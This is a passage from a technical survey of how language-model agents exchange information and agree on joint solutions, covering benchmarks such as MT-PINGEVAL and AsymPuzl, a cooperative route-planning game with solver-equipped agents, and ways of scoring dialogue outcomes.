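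Even the problems listed as P can be impractical to solve, because the running time is polynomial in the number of possible states. If each of the 30 coin counts in the six-room game can be anything from 0 to 9, there are $10^{30}$ possible boards.

Pynadath and Tambe also analysed a single decision about whether to send a message. Two helicopters, an escort and a transport, cross enemy territory with a radar station somewhere on the way. The transport has to fly low and slowly until it learns that the escort has destroyed the radar. It may see this for itself, or the escort can send it a message, which carries a penalty. Pynadath and Tambe proved that, assuming no other messages follow, the escort should tell the transport if and only if the expected gain is at least as large as the penalty.

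An earlier program called STEAM uses a simple approximation, and sends the message if

$$\tau\,C_{mt}>C_c,$$

where $\tau$ is the chance that the partner would otherwise miss the event, $C_{mt}$ is the loss if it does and $C_c$ is the cost of the message.

The researchers varied the penalty for sending a message and the transport's chance of seeing the explosion. On average, always telling earned 0.161 less reward than working out the exact gain each time, and never telling earned 0.160 less. STEAM earned 0.063 or 0.083 less, depending on its setting for $C_{mt}$. Always telling did worst when the penalty was high and the transport would probably have seen the explosion anyway, while never telling did worst when the penalty was low and the transport would probably have missed it. For a given penalty and chance of seeing the explosion, STEAM either always sent the message or never did, whereas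 the exact calculation also took into account how far the transport still had to fly.

An exhaustive search found a better policy for cases where the transport was likely to see the explosion. The escort waits one step and sends the message only if the transport is still flying low. This policy added just 0.011 units on average, and the search took over 150 minutes instead of under 5 seconds. In a conversation, an agent can similarly hold back a fact until its partner's next message shows whether the partner already has it.

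When the world changes, agents also have to decide how often to speak. In simulations from *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (2011), two agents trying to meet sent more messages when they were less certain where their own moves would take them. Coin counts don't change, so an agent has less reason to repeat them.

### The same budget over more turns

If replies help agents choose what to say next, several short messages should be at least as useful as one long message. *MT-PINGEVAL* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models.

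They first define how much interaction a game needs. Fix a maximum message length and a target score. A game is *level-k interactive* if $k$ messages are enough for one player to reach the target:

- At level 0, the player can answer without help.
- At level 1, a single message from the partner is enough.
- At level 2, the player can ask a question and use the reply, as in Chu and Shen's lookup task with a long table.
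- At level 3, the partner might list what it has, the player might say which items it has too, and the partner might then describe those items in detail.

Any game that is solvable with $k$ messages is also solvable with $k+1$, so the interesting games are those that need at least two. The level depends on the message limit, the target and the players' skill, and researchers can't calculate it from the rules alone. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore use it as a guide for designing games. They chose five in which the private information is hard to put into a short text:

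- **Chess.** Each player sees a position from the same game, and they have to decide which came first. Guessing is right half the time.
- **COVR.** Each player sees one photograph, and they have to answer a question about both.
- **MD3.** One player describes a photograph, and the other has to find it among six or say that it isn't there.
- **Tangram.** This has the same rules as MD3, but with four abstract shapes.
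- **Name game.** Each player has a list of 9, 16 or 25 people with five features each, and they have to find the one person who is on both lists.

Each player could send up to 128 tokens in total. The researchers divided this allowance over 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns, counting both players' turns, so the limit for each message fell from 128 tokens with 2 turns to 16 tokens with 16 turns. Private reasoning didn't count towards the limit. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Qwen-VL 8B and Gemma 3 12B on 1,000 examples of each game.

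Success should never fall as the number of turns rises, because the players can always copy their two-turn conversation. With two turns, one player sends a message of up to 128 tokens and the other answers. With 16 turns, they can do the same if the first player sends that message in eight pieces and the second waits for all of them before answering. They may do better if the second player replies along the way and the first adapts the later pieces to those replies.

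In most of the games, scores stayed flat or fell with more turns. On COVR, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking, fell from 61.5% at two turns to 58.8% at 16. Without thinking, the same model rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, so replies may have partly replaced private reasoning. Most other differences on COVR were small and not statistically significant. In chess, the Gemini models without thinking improved somewhat with more turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to compare the number of pieces, which quickly settles most cases because that number never increases during a game.

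Performance fell most clearly in the two image-selection games, where every model did worse with more turns, mainly because the guesser answered too early. On MD3, even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its 16 available turns on average. Players gained nothing by saving turns, so a guesser with any real doubt should have asked another question, and the prompt stated that asking was better than guessing wrongly. An overconfident model would still stop early, because it would underestimate the value of another question.

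Scores rose substantially with more turns only in the name game, but there the models were mostly guessing. They usually named one person per turn, so more turns gave them more chances to hit the right one. Eisenstein and colleagues compared them with a program that proposed a random person each turn, without repeats. At 16 turns, the program beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking.

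Newer Gemini Flash models showed similar trends. In a separate test, the researchers kept the length of each message fixed, so extra turns also allowed more text in total. Gemini 3.5 Flash improved at chess with more turns, but still didn't improve consistently on COVR or the image-selection games. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026.

In an earlier study, people played a game much like MD3, speaking instead of writing. They succeeded in 86% to 91% of cases, more often than any of the models, and typically exchanged a few short turns, using about 60 tokens per conversation between them. The comparison is rough. The people had to rule out 12 wrong images, while the models had at most six, but the people always knew that the right image was there. They also had no limit on tokens or turns, and had to solve as many examples as possible in five minutes. But each pair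 of models left most of its 256 tokens unused, so the token limit doesn't explain the models' lower success rate.

Agents also waste extra turns if they keep trying the same thing. In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) gave pairs of GPT-4o agents up to 30 turns on four visual tasks, such as guiding a partner across a map that only one of them could see. The pairs succeeded in 60.5% of 400 conversations, and in the failed ones, the agents often repeated a strategy that had already failed. Instructions aimed at the most common errors raised the success rate to 70.5%.

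### Sending everything at once

The opposite policy is for each agent to send its whole view immediately. *AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025) uses a puzzle in which this works perfectly. The solution is a row of coloured shapes. Alice knows only the order of the shapes, and Bob knows only the colour of each shape. Each keeps a draft of the solution that the other can't see, and they succeed when both drafts are right. Messages can be any length, so the agents can finish in two turns if each sends everything it knows.

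GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 did this and solved every puzzle, from three pieces to 20. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 tended to exchange one piece of information at a time. GPT-4o solved 80.0% of the five-piece puzzles and Claude 3.5 solved 83.3%, but each solved only 16.7% of the 20-piece puzzles. A single GPT-4o agent with all the information solved every 20-piece puzzle, and a single Claude 3.5 agent solved 93.3%, so the puzzle itself wasn't the obstacle.

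The weakest models, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3.2-11B, solved none of the puzzles as pairs. They tended to ignore each other's messages. In one example, two Llama agents kept repeating themselves. Llama also overcorrected, changing each position in its draft more than four times on average when one change should have been enough, while GPT-3.5-turbo often left wrong positions unchanged.

In a later version of the study, models changed how they shared information as the puzzles grew. With five pieces, Llama 3.3 70B usually sent its full view and solved every puzzle. With longer puzzles, it began asking for a few pieces at a time, and its success rate fell to 63.3% at ten pieces and zero at 20. Its questions started to include wrong information, and the errors built up.

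These results don't prove that sending everything caused the success. GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 are also stronger models, and Cadet and colleagues didn't have any model switch to a different policy. The design also favours complete messages, because an agent sees only the latest exchange and has to rely on its draft to remember earlier answers.

More information didn't always help either. In the first version, Claude 3.5 solved 83.3% of five-piece puzzles when the program told each agent whether the two drafts were correct. When the program also listed the wrong positions in both drafts, the success rate fell to 36.7%. Claude 3.5 was apparently unable to ignore the details about a draft it couldn't see, though an ideal agent could have ignored them.

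Sending everything is the right policy when it fits into a message, the partner can understand and process it, and sending it uses few resources compared with what is at stake. The travellers' 15 coin counts easily meet these conditions. Sending a long list may still be best if the decision depends on nearly all of it, as in the house with two large wings, but not if the partner needs a single entry from a long manual and can ask for it.

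Format can be a bigger obstacle than length. A player in MD3 can't paste a photograph into the chat, and no 128-token description captures all of it, so the player has to guess which details will set it apart or wait for the guesser to ask. Privacy may also rule out full disclosure. A conference organiser who knows a confidential reason why a reviewer should not judge a paper can give that pairing a low score without revealing the reason.

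## Turning exchanged information into one agreed solution

Player 2 tells player 1, "I get 8 coins to the bathroom." To use this to improve the route, player 1 has to work out which corridor player 2 means, remember the count, add its own coins and find a trip that makes good use of the total. The players then have to agree on one trip and both submit it. They can lose coins at any of these steps, even if player 2 chose the right thing to say.

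### Making sure a message has arrived

*Grounding* means making sure that both agents understand a message in the same way and know that they do. In the account that the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan gave in 1991, one person presents information and the other accepts it (summarised in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026). The information becomes common ground only when there is enough evidence that the listener has understood and accepted it (*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, 2026).

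On the first four-room board, player 2 has 8 coins between the living room and the bathroom, and player 1 has 1. If player 1 just replies "OK", player 2 can't tell which corridor player 1 has in mind. The reply "8 plus my 1 makes 9 from the living room" shows that they mean the same one. If player 1 had thought they meant the corridor from the kitchen, it would have said "8 plus my 7 makes 15 from the kitchen", and player 2 could have corrected it at once.

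People try to minimize this work, which Clark and Brennan called the principle of least collaborative effort. Language models seem to do even less. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* cites a finding that they produce fewer grounding replies than people and tend to presume common ground instead of building it. Presuming common ground saves words but hides errors, as when two agents count the rows of a maze from opposite ends and agree on every coordinate while meaning different cells.

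Partners can also begin to misunderstand each other after a good start. *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (2025) studies conversations in which one person guides another along a route, but their maps differ. It tracks what each partner takes an expression to refer to throughout the conversation, instead of treating grounding as a single end point.

### Four versions of one agent

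Jeknić and colleagues built their first agent for the travellers' game by prompting GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. At each turn, the agent wrote out its reasoning, a list of formal actions and a message to its partner. The actions included suggesting, accepting or rejecting part of a route, requesting or reporting coin counts, and submitting a final route. The agent could see its own coin counts and a list of its past actions.

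This baseline forgot counts its partner had reported, and sometimes treated its own as already shared when they weren't. It lost track of which rooms were left, so some of its routes were incomplete. In one example of deference, it calculated that its partner's suggestion would bring the pair 9 coins and its own best alternative 11, but accepted the partner's suggestion because it suited the partner's coins better.

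Jeknić and colleagues then added one component at a time. The second version keeps a record of the partner's coins. After every message, a separate call to the language model picks out any new counts and adds them to a copy of the partner's board. This module had trouble with messages that accepted a suggestion and then gave the coins available "from there", because it couldn't identify the place "there" referred to.

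The third version keeps one list of the rooms the players have agreed to visit and another of the rooms that remain. The module that reads messages is given the last agreed room, which helps it interpret "from there". The fourth version adds an exact solver, which combines the two boards at each turn and finds the best full trip that starts with the agreed rooms. The agent is prompted to base its suggestions and questions on that trip.

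Each version played 100 games with a copy of itself, on boards drawn at random from a set of six. A route is valid if it visits every room once and returns to the start. The last column below shows the share of valid routes that were optimal.

| Version | Same route submitted | Valid route | Joint optimum | Optimal share of valid routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99 | 71 | 28 | 39% |
| With a record of the partner's coins | 100 | 65 | 25 | 38% |
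| With a list of agreed rooms as well | 99 | 86 | 17 | 20% |
| With an exact solver as well | 98 | 98 | 45 | 46% |

If only one of the 60 trips is best, choosing a valid trip at random would find it about 2% of the time, so even the weakest version did far better than chance. But the baseline pairs submitted the same invalid route in 28 games, an error either player could have caught by counting the rooms.

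### Why two additions lowered the score

The record of the partner's coins made little difference. The drop from 28 to 25 optimal games could easily be chance, and the share of valid routes that were optimal hardly changed. Jeknić and colleagues suggest that the record improves the agent's knowledge of its partner, which neither score measures. This only partly explains the result, because an agent that knows more about its partner's coins should find better routes if it can use the numbers. GPT-4o still had to add up the coins and compare the routes itself, and it still lost track of the rooms.

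The list of agreed rooms had a larger but mixed effect. Valid routes rose from 65 to 86 because the agent could see which rooms were left, but the share of valid routes that were optimal fell by about half. Jeknić and colleagues attribute this trade-off to storing partial solutions. The agent can add a room to the list but cannot remove one, so an early mistake stays in the route.

The researchers made other changes at the same time. They replaced the history of past actions with the two lists, so the agent lost its record of what it had asked and reported. They also merged two reasoning steps into one, so the agent no longer had a separate step for naming the information it still needed.

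The example conversation in the prompt may also have done some harm. The examples for all four versions use the same coin counts, on which the best possible total is 52. Three of the examples end with a 52-coin trip, but the one for the third version ends with a 50-coin trip. Its players have reached the bathroom and still have to visit the kitchen and the children's room. They go to the children's room first, which brings 9 coins, instead of the kitchen, which brings 7. Their corridor home from the kitchen then brings 3 coins, while the corridor home from the children's room would have brought 7. An agent that copied this example would take the best next step and lose coins at the end. The results don't show how much the example mattered, and with 100 games on only six boards, part of the drop could still be luck.

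The solver clearly helped. Every route the pairs agreed on was valid, and 45 were optimal. In the other 53 games, though, two agents with exact solvers agreed on a suboptimal route. A solver's answer is only as good as the numbers and agreed rooms it receives, and the agent still has to use that answer.

### Human partners

Jeknić and colleagues also had people play 50 games with the baseline and 50 with the solver version. The pairs found the joint optimum in five games with the baseline and ten with the solver version, a difference that could be due to chance.

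The introduction to their paper gives a higher figure for the solver version, 32%. The two figures would be consistent if the higher one excludes 19 incomplete games out of the 50, since 10 out of 31 is 32%. In those games, the players may never have agreed on a route, or the person may not have submitted the agreed route.

Jeknić and colleagues have no games between two people to compare with, so it is hard to judge whether 20% is a poor result. Two people might find the optimum less often, since neither would have a solver, or more often, if people understand each other's messages more reliably than the agent did. The drop from 45% in self-play doesn't show whether 20% is poor either, because both players had a solver in self-play.

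The agents also differed in how much of a trip they suggested to people at once. The baseline named only the next room in 65.5% of its suggestions and a whole trip in 23.1%. The solver version had a whole trip available at every turn, yet it named only the next room in 91.6% of its suggestions and a whole trip in 4.2%.

### Building the route room by room

In self-play too, nearly all suggestions named only the next room. The lowest share for any player in any version was 73.5%. A pair that works this way can miss the joint optimum even if both players know every coin count. Suppose the corridors of a four-room house hold these joint totals:

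| L–K | L–B | L–A | K–B | K–A | B–A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The players start in the living room and always choose the next corridor with the most coins. They first go to the kitchen for 10 coins. From there they go to the bathroom, because that corridor brings 6 coins and the one to the attic only 5. Only the attic is left, and the corridor there brings 1 coin. The corridor back to the living room brings 1 more, for a total of 18.

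The trip L-B-K-A would have brought 8 + 6 + 5 + 1 = 20 coins, and L-K-A-B would have brought 10 + 5 + 1 + 8 = 24. Taking the best next corridor each time therefore led to the worst of the three trips. The players went wrong at the second step, where they gained one coin by choosing the bathroom over the attic but gave up the 8-coin corridor home.

A solver can't repair this once the players have agreed on L, K and B, because L-K-B-A is then the only trip left. With six rooms, the first agreed corridor leaves 24 of the 60 trips, the second leaves 6 and the third leaves 2. The first choice rules out the most trips, and the players make it when they have exchanged the fewest numbers.

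Room-by-room proposals are short, the partner can answer them with a few numbers, and a list of agreed rooms keeps the route valid. The players could keep these advantages if they treated the list as a draft. After every new fact, the solver would search all the trips again, including those that don't start with the agreed rooms, and the agent would propose a change whenever the solver found a better trip. In the example, reversing the last two rooms is enough. It replaces K–B and L–A, worth 7 coins together, with K–A and L–B, worth 13.

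### Accepting too readily

Either player could also have stopped a poor route by rejecting it, but rejections made up only 0.1% of the agents' actions. That figure may understate disagreement, because an agent can also reject a suggestion by making a different one. When the agents explicitly rejected a suggestion, they followed with a counterproposal. Still, in 53 of the solver version's games, both players accepted a trip that could have been better.

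Accepting a partner's proposed trip is reasonable if the partner has already taken both players' coins into account. The partner can't have done this at the start of the conversation, so an agent should object then if it knows of another trip whose expected total is higher by more than the cost of discussing it.

Yao and colleagues found that models playing a game of buying from a common stock accepted proposals too early. Some models told their partner what to buy, usually in the first message, before either had described its projects. In first rounds, partners followed 20.4% of these proposals exactly, and about two in five of those led to a result below the joint optimum. Of the three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the most proposals, at 44%, while GPT-5 mini accepted 21%.

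This problem persisted when the models had more information. In a test with one pair of models, Yao and colleagues showed both of them all the projects before they spoke. The pair overbought less often and earned more on average, but reached the joint optimum in 50.0% of rounds, down from 52.9%. After a round with an acceptable but imperfect result, they repeated the same purchases 46.7% of the time, up from 23.1%. Opposed interests can't fully explain this repetition. The models have separate rewards, so one might defend a plan because it suits that model best, but in the main experiment, repetition was most common when both could have had their best outcome at once.

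Eisenstein and colleagues found less reason for concern. In their chess game, the two Gemini 2.5 models with thinking often suggested an answer before committing to it, and the partner accepted correct suggestions far more often than wrong ones. Accepted suggestions were right 90% of the time for Flash and 95% for Pro, compared with 83.4% and 91.4% for all of their games. But the partners still accepted many wrong suggestions, Pro at about the rate expected by chance and Flash more often.

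The type of error may explain part of the difference between the games. A wrong answer about which chess position came first conflicts with something on the partner's own board, whereas the partner can object to a 50-coin trip only by searching for a better one. *AgentsNet* (2025), which tests networks of language-model agents that can talk only to their neighbours, fits this pattern. When the task was to assign colours without clashes, agents noticed conflicts between other agents and helped to resolve them. But they generally accepted the information and strategies that their neighbours sent, and sometimes failed to question wrong assumptions or ineffective plans.

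An agent may accept a bad proposal even after spotting the problem with it. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes bargaining games in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept 13 offers that would have lost it money, although it knew its own value or cost. In 11 of these cases, it recommended rejecting the offer in its written explanation. Bargaining is a different problem, but agents on a team could also act against their own reasoning. A program can guard against this by checking each acceptance against the numbers. In the travellers' game, it could hold back an acceptance whenever the solver had found a better trip.

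After accepting, both players also have to stick to the agreement. In the game of Yao and colleagues, models sometimes agreed on a split and then bought something else. Some worked out their purchases from scratch without referring to the split they had proposed. A language model judge found broken agreements in 14.8% of rounds when the projects were private and 13.8% when both models could see everything. The agents of Jeknić and colleagues rarely had this problem, since they nearly always submitted identical routes.

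### Coins that nobody has mentioned

The solver needs a number for every corridor, including those the partner hasn't mentioned yet, so Jeknić and colleagues had it count the partner's unknown coins as 0. The real counts are never below 1 (they run from 1 to 6 on the example board in the prompts), so a corridor looks better as soon as the partner mentions it, however low the count.

Suppose player 2 has reported only one count on a four-room board, the 2 coins between the living room and the bathroom. If every count from 1 to 6 is equally likely, an unknown count averages 3.5.

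| Trip | Player 1's coins | Estimated total with unknowns as 0 | Estimated total with unknowns as 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-K-B-A | 18 | 18 | 32 |
| L-B-K-A | 17 | 19 | 29.5 |
| L-K-A-B | 13 | 15 | 25.5 |

If player 1 treats each unknown count as zero, the 2 coins it has heard about make it switch from its favourite, L-K-B-A, to L-B-K-A. But 2 coins is a low count, which should have made player 1 less keen on that corridor. L-K-B-A stays ahead by 2.5 coins if player 1 uses the average for each unknown count instead. A trip's total is a sum, so filling in averages always identifies the trip with the highest expected total.

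The right average depends on how the partner chooses what to report. In the example conversations, players tend to mention their best corridors first. If player 2 says its three best corridors from a room hold 6, 5 and 4 coins, the other two can't hold more than 4. If each is equally likely to hold anything from 1 to 4, they average 2.5, so the zeros are still too low, but by less.

The number used for unknown counts doesn't matter if the partner reports every corridor from each agreed room. Suppose the players have agreed to go from the living room to the kitchen and know all the counts for both rooms. Every remaining six-room trip then has three corridors with unknown counts, so replacing 0 with 3.5 adds the same amount to each trip's total. The bias arises when the partner reports only some of the corridors, such as the best three out of five.

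Zeros can also affect which questions get asked, because the solver version bases its questions on the current best trip and is less likely to ask about a corridor that a zero has kept off that trip. Filling every gap with 6, the highest possible count, would work better for choosing questions. If the best trip then contains no unknown corridor, it is certainly the joint optimum, because no other trip can reach a higher total even with the most favourable counts. If it does contain one, the agent should ask about that corridor.

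### Exchange, solve, check

With only 15 counts each, the players don't need to guess at all. A better procedure would go like this:

1. Each player sends all 15 counts in a fixed order, followed by their sum.
2. The partner adds up the counts it has recorded. If the sum is different, it asks for the list again.
3. Each player's solver searches all 60 trips, without any agreed rooms.
4. One player proposes the best trip and says how many coins each of them would collect on it.
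5. The other player compares this with its own solver's result. If the totals match, it accepts, and both submit the proposed trip. If they don't, the players compare their records corridor by corridor and solve the problem again.

On the example board in the prompts, one player would send counts totaling 51 and the other would send counts totaling 52. The solvers would find two trips worth 52 coins, L-E-A-B-K-C and L-E-K-C-B-A, where E is an empty room and C is the children's room. The players would still need a proposal, because their solvers might return different trips.

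The second solver also matters because player 1 may have recorded one of player 2's counts too low. Player 1's solver may then pass over the best trip and propose another on which every number is correct. If player 2 only checked its own coins on that trip, it would find nothing wrong. The sum in the first step catches any single wrong number, but not two errors that cancel out.

The agents that Jeknić and colleagues tested did not follow this procedure, so its success rate is unknown. Newer models may come close to following it without instructions, as GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 did in the coloured-shapes puzzle.

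Other recent designs also leave the calculation to a program. In *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (2026), a language model reads the conversation as evidence, and an explicit planner uses that evidence to choose the agents' actions. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) describes an agent that helps a decision-maker, such as a school district, with an optimisation problem. As they talk, the agent edits the constraints and the objective, calls a solver and interprets the result. When a new fact comes up, the agent can then solve the whole problem again instead of adjusting the old solution. The main difficulty is giving the agent tools strict enough for reliable optimisation but flexible enough for whatever the decision-maker asks.

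Wang and colleagues tested how much a solver helps when agents have to gather its inputs by talking. In one of their tasks, two agents plan a menu, and each knows only some of the ingredients and the guests' preferences. Their agent estimates the full situation from the conversation, plans a menu, and then either accepts the current proposal or writes a message. The score is the reward as a percentage of the best possible reward, and a menu that breaks a constraint scores zero.

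How much the solver helped Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, depended heavily on the inputs. When a single agent received all the information, correctly merged, the solver raised its score from 10.9 to 90.9. When two agents had to share the information through dialogue and then agree, the solver raised their score only from 4.8 to 18.8. Wang and colleagues explain that a wrong estimate of the situation makes the solver give a wrong answer. But some stronger models also ignored the solver's answer and did their own calculations.

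Their other main task offers some evidence that checking together is useful. Three agents must divide a set of jobs, and one of them makes the final decision. A single GPT-4.1-mini agent with all the information and a solver scored 44.8. Three copies of the model that each had all the information and could also discuss the plan scored 96.3. These agents had no private information to exchange, and Wang and colleagues credit the discussion with giving them a chance to reflect and correct errors. But the three copies also had several rounds to get the plan right, while the single agent had one, so a single agent that checked its own plan several times might gain just as much.

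## Scoring the result

A pair that agrees on L-K-B-A on the first four-room board collects 28 of a possible 36 coins. That is 78% of the maximum, but no trip on the board is worth less, so whether the pair did well depends on the measure.

### Same, valid and optimal

Scoring starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether both agents submitted the same solution, whether it obeys the rules, and whether it is the joint optimum. Jeknić and colleagues define these measures so that only an identical solution can count as valid, and only a valid one can count as optimal.

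Subtracting each score from the one before it, starting from the total number of games, gives the number of games that failed at each stage. In 100 games of self-play, the version of the agent with a list of agreed rooms scored 99, 86 and 17. One game therefore ended without a shared route, 13 ended with a shared route that broke the rules, and 69 ended with a valid route that could have been better.

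The share of optimal games is easy to understand but crude. On the example board in the agents' prompts, the best trip is worth 52 coins, and a 50-coin trip counts as a failure, the same as the worst trip. The measure also depends on the number of possible solutions. A pair that picked trips at random would find the optimum a third of the time with four rooms, but only about 2% of the time with six rooms if a single trip is best. An optimal rate of 33% would therefore match chance on the small board but be far above it on the large one.

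### Putting the reward on a scale

To give credit for near misses, an evaluator can use the reward itself. Let $R$ be the reward the pair obtained, and $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ the best and worst possible rewards. There are two common ways to normalise it:

$$\frac{R}{R_{\max}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}.$$

The first measure is the share of the maximum, and the second is the position in the range. *On Load Shedding in Complex Event Processing* (2013), a study of how to drop data from overloaded systems, defines the corresponding errors by dividing the gap $R_{\max}-R$ by the maximum or by the range. For L-K-B-A, the gap is 8 coins, which is 22% of the maximum but 100% of the range, so the trip scores 78% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

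The share of the maximum is high because every trip collects many coins. A pair that picked one of the three trips at random would average 30.7 coins, or 85% of the maximum, which is more than the 28 coins the other pair reached through dialogue. Random trips also score high with six rooms. The example board holds 103 coins, and a trip uses 6 of the 15 corridors, so a random trip collects 41.2 coins on average, or 79% of the best trip's 52.

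Adding coins that make no difference to the decision raises the share further. If every corridor on the four-room board held 10 more coins, each trip would gain 40. L-K-B-A would then be worth 68 out of 76, or 89% of the maximum, but its position in the range would still be 0%.

A weakness of the range is that it depends on the worst solution, however unlikely anyone is to choose it. If the evaluator counts two different submissions as an outcome worth 0 coins and includes it in the range, the range runs from 0 to 36 and the second formula becomes the same as the first. If the evaluator leaves failures out of the range but scores them 0%, a pair that agrees on the worst trip gets the same score as a pair that never agrees. The second formula is also undefined when all solutions are equally good, because it divides by zero.

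### Rank, excess cost and the length of the conversation

A third way to grade a solution is to count the possible solutions that are no better than it. Jeknić and colleagues gave their human players a score of this kind, from 0 to 100. Researchers who study the travelling-salesman problem use a similar measure called the domination ratio. *A domination algorithm for {0,1}-instances of the travelling salesman problem* (2014) notes that some simple, well-known methods return the single worst trip on certain maps. Choosing the richest next corridor did the same on the second four-room board.

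Ranks need a rule for ties. L-K-B-A ties with the other player's favourite, so it gets 67% if the rank is the share of the three trips that are no better than it, counting itself, but 0% if the rank is the share that are strictly worse. A rank also doesn't show how far apart the solutions are, since the second-best trip could be one coin behind the best or a hundred. To compute a rank, the evaluator needs all the solutions or, because their number grows so quickly, a random sample of them. Six rooms have 60 round trips, and 20 rooms have about 60 quadrillion.

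When people played with the solver version, 32% of games scored at least 90, compared with 26% with the baseline agent. The 32% in the paper's introduction is therefore the share of high-scoring games, not a second estimate of the share of optimal ones. A random valid trip would score at least 90 about a tenth of the time.

These percentages count unfinished games as failures. People completed 44 of 50 games with the baseline and 38 of 50 with the solver version. Most of the others ended because the person never pressed the submit button or hardly wrote to the agent. Counting only completed games raises the optimal share from 10% to 11% for the baseline and from 20% to 26% for the solver version. An evaluator might count only completed games to measure how well the agent reasons, but needs to count every game to measure how often users get a good route.

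*Excess cost*, or regret, leaves the gap in its original units:

$$R_{\max}-R.$$

For L-K-B-A it is 8 coins. Adding the same number of coins to every corridor doesn't change it, but doubling the coins in every corridor doubles it. It is the most useful measure when the units mean something, such as hours or money. With arbitrary units, it is the hardest measure to compare across tasks.

| Measure | L-K-B-A | Random trip, on average | L-B-K-A |
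|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 28 | 30.7 | 36 |
| Optimal | no | a third of the time | yes |
| Share of maximum | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Position in range | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Trips no better | 67% | 78% | 100% |
| Excess cost | 8 | 5.3 | 0 |

A high share of the maximum can thus come from a worthless conversation, and only a baseline reveals it. If $R_0$ is the average reward of a pair that doesn't talk, the gain from talking, as a share of the possible gain, is

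$$\frac{R-R_0}{R_{\max}-R_0}.$$

With a random trip as the baseline, the joint optimum scores 100% and L-K-B-A scores −50%. An evaluator should instead use the strongest baseline that the rules allow without talk. If one player may decide for both, that baseline is the best trip based on that player's own view, which is worth 28 coins here, and L-K-B-A scores zero. If both must submit the same trip, the baseline is a fixed trip that they agree on before seeing the board.

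The last quantity is the length of the conversation, in messages, words or tokens. Tokens are the fairest measure when agents write messages of very different lengths, and the count should include private reasoning if the aim is to measure total computing effort. Dividing the total by the number of successes, rather than the number of games, avoids making a pair that gives up early look efficient. *Beyond Task Success*, which studies language-model agents in a cooperative cooking game, also examines whether successful teams avoid redundant steps, respond to each other promptly, send useful signals and cope with a change of partner.

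### What an invalid answer is worth

In the menu-planning task of Wang and colleagues, an invalid menu scores zero, but they also report a more lenient score. A program removes dishes from the invalid menu until the rest is feasible, and the score is

$$\frac{R_{\text{kept}}}{R_{\max}}\times\frac{\text{dishes kept}}{\text{dishes proposed}}\times100.$$

The choice between the strict and lenient measures can change the conclusion. Adding a solver raised the score of Qwen3-32B pairs from 4.8 to 18.8 on the strict measure. It made no real difference on the lenient measure, where pairs scored 58.7 without the solver and 56.9 with it.

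Nearly all of the improvement in the strict score came from obeying the constraints more often. The pairs produced a valid menu in 7% of games without the solver and 25% with it. The average quality of the valid menus, calculated by dividing the strict score by this share, was about 72 without the solver and 75 with it.

The same division separates two stronger models. In a version where the agents read descriptions of the guests instead of numerical preferences, GPT-5.1 scored 56.0 and GLM-4.7 scored 65.0 on the strict measure, a difference that could be chance. GPT-5.1's menus were valid in only 60% of games, compared with 95% for GLM-4.7, but its valid menus averaged about 93, compared with about 68. On the lenient measure, GPT-5.1 led by 79.9 to 67.0. A cook who can drop a dish at the last moment might therefore prefer GPT-5.1, but its lower rate of valid menus matters more if the menu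 has to be served as written.

### Which optimum to compare with

Together, the travellers know every coin count, so the true best trip is also the best given their pooled knowledge. When some facts are hidden from both agents, the two can differ.

Suppose two conference organisers have to assign Ana and Ben to papers 1 and 2. Between them, they know that Ana's score for paper 1 is 60 and that Ben's score for paper 2 is 60. Neither has seen the other two scores, which average 50 in such problems. They should choose the assignment they know, which totals 120, over the other, which has an expected total of 100. If the hidden scores turn out to be 90 and 80, the organisers get only 71% of the true best total of 170, even though they made no mistake, but 100% of the best they could expect given their pooled knowledge.

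Lin and colleagues use the pooled standard in their reviewer-assignment game. They replace each unseen score with its average, given what both agents saw, and then find the best matching. The pair's own matching must be scored with the same averages. Otherwise, two organisers who ignored what they knew and chose the other assignment would score 170 out of 120, or 142%, through luck.

The pooled standard is the right one for judging a conversation, while the true best shows how much the pair would gain from collecting more information. Wang and colleagues divide by the true best in their task with descriptions of guests, but the descriptions may leave out some preferences, so a score below 100 may be partly due to missing information.

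### The three environments of Lin and colleagues

The first environment, the reviewer game, simulates a conference with a partly hidden table of 64 scores. Lin and colleagues draw each score uniformly between 0 and 100. They keep a game only if the best matching from pooled knowledge is worth at least 1.25 times what either player would achieve alone by treating every unseen score as 50. A player working alone this way can therefore get at most 80% of the pooled optimum, which serves as a baseline for play without dialogue.

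In the second environment, an assistant helps a user plan a visit to three places in a city. The assistant has a database of restaurants, parks, museums and other sites, with their prices, features and locations. The user has ten preferences, such as a budget or a liking for outdoor seating, and knows only roughly how strong each one is. Only the assistant may propose an itinerary, but the user sees each proposal's score and a breakdown of it. This imitates a person's ability to recognize a good plan. The score for the final itinerary measures where it falls between the worst and best possible ones.

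In the third environment, an assistant helps two travellers choose flights that are cheap, avoid their commitments and arrive at about the same time. The assistant sees each traveller's 30 possible flights and both work calendars, but not the personal calendars or how much each appointment matters. It talks to each traveller separately, so it also has to decide whom to ask. The score is again the position in the range.

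Pairs of people reached about 90% of the best possible score in the first two environments and nearly 100% in the third. In the reviewer game, a score of 90% closes at least half of the gap between working alone and the pooled optimum. Games typically took about eight minutes. People used 18 messages on average to assign reviewers, 9 to plan an itinerary and 11 to arrange flights. Some pairs of organisers read out everything they could see before deciding, but this made the conversations very long, and most pairs did something else.

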